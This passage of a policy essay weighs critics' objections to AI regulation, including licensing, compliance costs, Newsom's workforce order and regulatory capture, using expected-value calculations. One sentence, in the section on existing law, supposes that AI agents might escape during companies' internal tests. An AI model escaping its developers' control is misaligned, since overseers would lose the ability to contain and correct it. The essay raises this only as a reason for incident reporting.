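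Cochrane objects most strongly to requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, a requirement some of the signatories support. A chatbot is a means of communication, and he says governments that regulate communication in advance usually end up censoring it. He expects the regulator's first test to be a question like who really won the 2020 election. This is a serious danger of licensing, because officials who can block a model can demand changes to its answers, a power that a duty to report cyberattacks doesn't give them.

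His historical examples also mostly concern restrictions. He blames vague fears for holding back nuclear power for a generation and for denying Europeans the benefits of genetically modified food. In the running example, the 350 units lost under strict limits represent losses of this kind.

Cochrane made similar arguments before the letter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints the conclusion of an essay in which he told readers to "just relax". As an example of the thinking he opposed, he quoted Daron Acemoglu, who wanted more attention to how disruptive innovation could affect democratic institutions. Acemoglu later signed the 2026 letter. A milder critique, *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, points out that many signatories are already doing the research they call for, and suggests that the results would make a better open letter.

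### Governor Newsom's order

In the same podcast, Cochrane criticized an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on May 21. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) describes an order that mostly commissions studies and collects data. State agencies must report on early signs of job losses, build a public dashboard of AI's effects on each sector, and, within 180 days, recommend changes to the law requiring employers to give notice of mass layoffs. They must also review severance pay and look for ways to expand worker ownership of companies.

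Cochrane calls these old answers in search of a new question. He says people have been promoting worker-owned companies for 70 years and now cite AI as a new reason for them. He also thinks job protections could cause the unemployment they are meant to prevent, because companies hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss. Another critic says in the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento* that concern about job losses is "running well ahead of the evidence".

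The objection about hiring is a good argument against generous mandatory severance, but California has so far only agreed to study that policy. The dashboard and the report would help supply the evidence that both critics say is missing. If job losses never appear, the state will have lost only some officials' time.

The order addresses the labor market and does not directly regulate AI systems, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026). Someone could therefore agree with everything Cochrane says about the order and still support a safety law such as New York's RAISE Act.

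### What compliance costs

From the New World's *AI 2027*, a critique of forecasts of rapid AI progress, cites policy analyst Will Rinehart's estimate that a business might need up to 1,140 hours to comply with a single federal reporting rule for AI. That is more than half a year's work for one person. The critique calls such laws "jobs programs for lawyers" and warns that dozens of them, applied to tens of thousands of companies, would support a billion-dollar compliance industry.

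Assuming a fairly high rate of $300 an hour, 1,140 hours of this work cost $342,000. That is less than 0.07% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but almost 7% for one that earns $5 million. Reporting rules that barely affect large firms can therefore seriously hurt small ones.

The total cost depends mainly on how many companies the rules cover. Suppose one unit in the running example is worth $1 billion, so the expected harm from AGI with no new rules is $1 trillion. If ten developers each had to comply with ten rules of this size every year for ten years, they would spend $342 million, or about a third of a unit. If a single rule of this size covered 10,000 companies, they would spend $3.4 billion in one year. That is more than 3 units, enough for a skeptic at 1% to oppose the rule. The true costs would be higher, because these figures leave out delayed products and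 the time of engineers who would otherwise be improving them.

Rules that initially cover ten companies may eventually cover many more. Jaokar's *Regulatory Capture* quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who has long thought AGI is decades away. Ng opposes reporting requirements based on the computing power used to train a model, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". As computing gets cheaper, he argues, small companies without compliance departments will cross the threshold. He adds that governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time.

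New York's law partly addresses Ng's objection by exempting developers with lower revenue from some of its duties, but its reporting duties apply to any developer above the computing threshold. Legislators could keep raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, though that would be unwise if small companies were by then building models as dangerous as today's largest.

Ng's point about growing burdens could be decisive for a skeptic at 1%. If the yearly burden starts at the level in the table and grows by 23% a year, it averages about three times that level over ten years, the most this skeptic should accept. At 10% growth, the average is about 1.6 times the starting level. A skeptic who supports light oversight therefore has good reason to want both a limit on what regulators can add without a new law and the expiry date that guards against light oversight becoming strict limits.

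Differences between state laws add to the cost. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* complains that a national company has to follow every change in Colorado's law while other states make their own choices. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* says that AI companies and their investors have spent years and a great deal of money lobbying with this argument. That is a reason to check their figures, but complying with several different laws does cost more than complying with one. A single federal reporting rule would solve the problem, and a skeptic could prefer one without opposing oversight.

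Opponents of a pause sometimes point to a larger harm, the deaths that AGI could have prevented had it arrived sooner. About 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If AGI could cure most diseases and aging, a one-year delay might lead to nearly that many deaths, so a pause of that length would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. This argument applies only to strict limits, and it is an odd one for an AGI skeptic to use, because someone who thinks AGI is decades away can't consistently claim that a pause this year would delay an imminent cure for aging.

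### Whether existing law is enough

Michael Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He objects to treating AI as a single technology ("There is no 'one' AI") because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. He also rejects industry self-regulation, because it has succeeded mostly in fields where little harm is possible, such as video games.

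The article's headline compares fear of AI extinction to panic over Covid, and its subheading is "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". The comparison is a fair warning about emergency measures. Governments closed schools and businesses within weeks, before they knew much about the harm this would do, and a sudden pause on AI development could repeat that mistake. The comparison applies less well to light oversight. Incident reporting is less like a lockdown than like counting cases and publishing the results, which was one of the least controversial things governments did about Covid.

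If Lind is right, new rules prevent less harm in the running example, because existing law would prevent some of it anyway. For a skeptic at 1%, new rules would still be worthwhile unless existing law provided more than two thirds of the protection expected from light oversight.

Lind supports his case by pointing out that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both think existing law applies to AI. Trump did write that the government could find wrongdoing "very easily" with the existing justice system. But in the post Lind quotes, Khan says the government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". She opposes using new proposals as an excuse not to enforce old laws, which is not an argument against light oversight.

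Laws against hacking already apply to AI companies, but prosecutors can't investigate an accident they never hear about. Sector regulators also may not cover agents that escape during a company's internal tests. Even a post by the Cato Institute (2026), the libertarian institute that hosted Cochrane, describes the risks from frontier models as "very much real" and existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate them. It adds that complexity is no excuse for inaction.

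### Who ends up writing the rules

Sacks warns about regulatory capture through burdensome rules, but capture can also mean lax rules that let established companies do as they like.

Cochrane shares Sacks's suspicion. He argues that AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models that become outdated within months, so they badly want protection from anyone who could build on their ideas more cheaply. He compares them to banks, which know more about banking than their regulators do and whose advice on regulation always seems to help banks. He also notes that warnings about AI's enormous power help companies attract investors.

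An industry proposal gives this suspicion some support. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an American-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which Wall Street firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could decide whether a new competitor's model reaches the market.

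The big AI companies' response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, is partial evidence against the claim that such regulation serves their interests. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. It would have created a state "Board of Frontier Models", according to the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025). Many opponents called it an attempt at capture by the big AI companies, but OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic did so only after the drafters had taken its comments into account.

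Synthetic Minds' *The AI's Rulebook Is Up for Sale* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants to shape AI rules, while a fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was assembling $125 million for candidates who favor lighter rules. If most of the industry's political money is going toward weak regulation, that is another reason to think regulatory capture is more likely to make oversight useless than oppressive.

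Supporters of regulation accept that regulatory capture is a real danger and propose ways to limit it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. The Washington Examiner notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might start with only a handful and so would be easier to capture. It recommends that members have no say over which companies the rules cover, and that federal officials genuinely review the body's decisions.

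Supporters of a similar body reply in Lawfare that every regulatory scheme risks capture and that careful governance can reduce the risk. Under their plan, though, foreign AI companies would have to follow the body's rules without a vote or a seat on its board. American developers would thus help write rules for their foreign competitors, the kind of arrangement Cochrane warns about.

The running example shows how likely capture must be to change a skeptic's mind. Suppose that captured rules prevent no harm and cost 3 units instead of 1 because they keep out some competitors. A skeptic at 1% then faces an expected loss of 13 if the rules are captured and about 8 if they aren't. Light oversight is worse than no new rules only if the chance of capture is above about 40%.

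A cynical skeptic might well put it that high for an approval body run by the companies. Such a high estimate would be harder to justify for a duty to publish reports, because publishing doesn't give a company control over whether its rivals can sell their products. Strict limits are the most exposed, since a license to build AI is worth more when fewer companies have one.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes the broader objection that safety rules which centralize power could undo the gains of the Enlightenment. It recommends regulating high-risk uses of AI and supporting open models. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation, this objection applies to rules on who may build or share AI, and only weakly to disclosure rules.

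### Governments as a source of danger

Some opponents of regulation take the risk of catastrophe seriously but trust governments even less than they trust AI companies. Politicians answer to voters in their own country at the next election. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live elsewhere or haven't been born, so politicians have little reason to protect them. Governments have neglected climate change and public debt for similar reasons.

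Governments also compete with one another militarily. They regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated in many countries, while they built enough nuclear weapons to destroy civilization. On this view, they will treat AI the same way, restraining companies that might have cured diseases and exempting their own armies. Even successful campaigns for regulation can backfire. In the 1970s, American environmentalists won laws that required lengthy reviews of new projects, and opponents of solar and wind farms now use those reviews to delay construction.

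But governments can build military AI whether or not they regulate companies. If Congress repealed every reporting rule, the Pentagon would still want autonomous weapons. The argument is therefore a good reason to want rules that also bind governments, but a much weaker reason to leave companies unregulated. Regulation would make things worse only if it gave governments more control over AI or held back safer developers more than dangerous ones.

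Light oversight could conceivably backfire, for example if military planners learned from incident reports which systems make the best weapons. Suppose the AGI loss would rise by 300 units if oversight backfired and fall by 300 if it didn't. A skeptic who sees a 1% chance that AGI is near should still support oversight unless the chance of it backfiring is above about one in three. Few of the mechanisms that critics describe seem that likely to follow from a duty to report accidents.

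Stricter limits are more likely to backfire. A government that can decide who trains advanced AI can reserve the best systems for itself, and a pause that exempts the military would leave development to the organizations with the strongest reason to build weapons. Someone who fears AGI and distrusts governments has to weigh these risks against the harm a pause would prevent.
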